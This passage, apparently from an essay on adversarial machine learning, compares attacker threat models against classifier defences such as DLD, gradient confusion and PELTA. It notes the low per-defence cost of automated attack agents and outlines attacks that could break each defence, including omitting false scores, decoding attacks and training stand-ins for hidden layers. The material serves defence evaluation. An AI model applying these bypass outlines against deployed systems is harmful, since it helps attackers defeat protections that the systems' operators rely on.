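An agent that writes new code for each defence makes the shortage of experts matter less. Such an agent is not a fixed procedure, so Tramèr and colleagues may still be right that no fixed procedure breaks every defence. In the 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

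### Facts and assumptions about the attacker

Much of the dispute comes from people judging the same defence against different attackers.

| What the attacker has | False scores (DLD, gradient confusion) | Hidden layers (PELTA) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | No protection, since the attacker can leave out the false scores | The enclave has already failed |
| The model without its first layers | Not designed for this | Stops many attacks that use a random stand-in |
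| Scores from a limited number of queries | Reduces the success of the attacks tested | No protection claimed |
| Labels only | No protection | No protection claimed |
| A similar model to transfer from | No protection | No protection claimed |

Some disagreements are about what belongs in a cell, and experiments can settle them. Researchers could run the decoding attack on DLD, try many short searches against gradient confusion, or train a stand-in for PELTA's hidden layers. If those attacks worked, the defences would fail against the attackers their designers chose, and we could reject them without adopting the strict view.

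Choosing a row means judging who will attack. Experiments on CIFAR-10 cannot show whether a company's attackers will obtain its weights, and a bank and a photo-sorting service may reasonably choose different rows. A designer who claims protection in one row should name that attacker, the query limit and anything the defence needs to keep secret.

Robustness against an attacker who has the whole model is the strongest result in the table, because that attacker can do everything the others can. Robustness against an attacker who sees only scores does not guarantee robustness against the others, and it lasts only until someone leaks the weights or finds a similar model to practise on.
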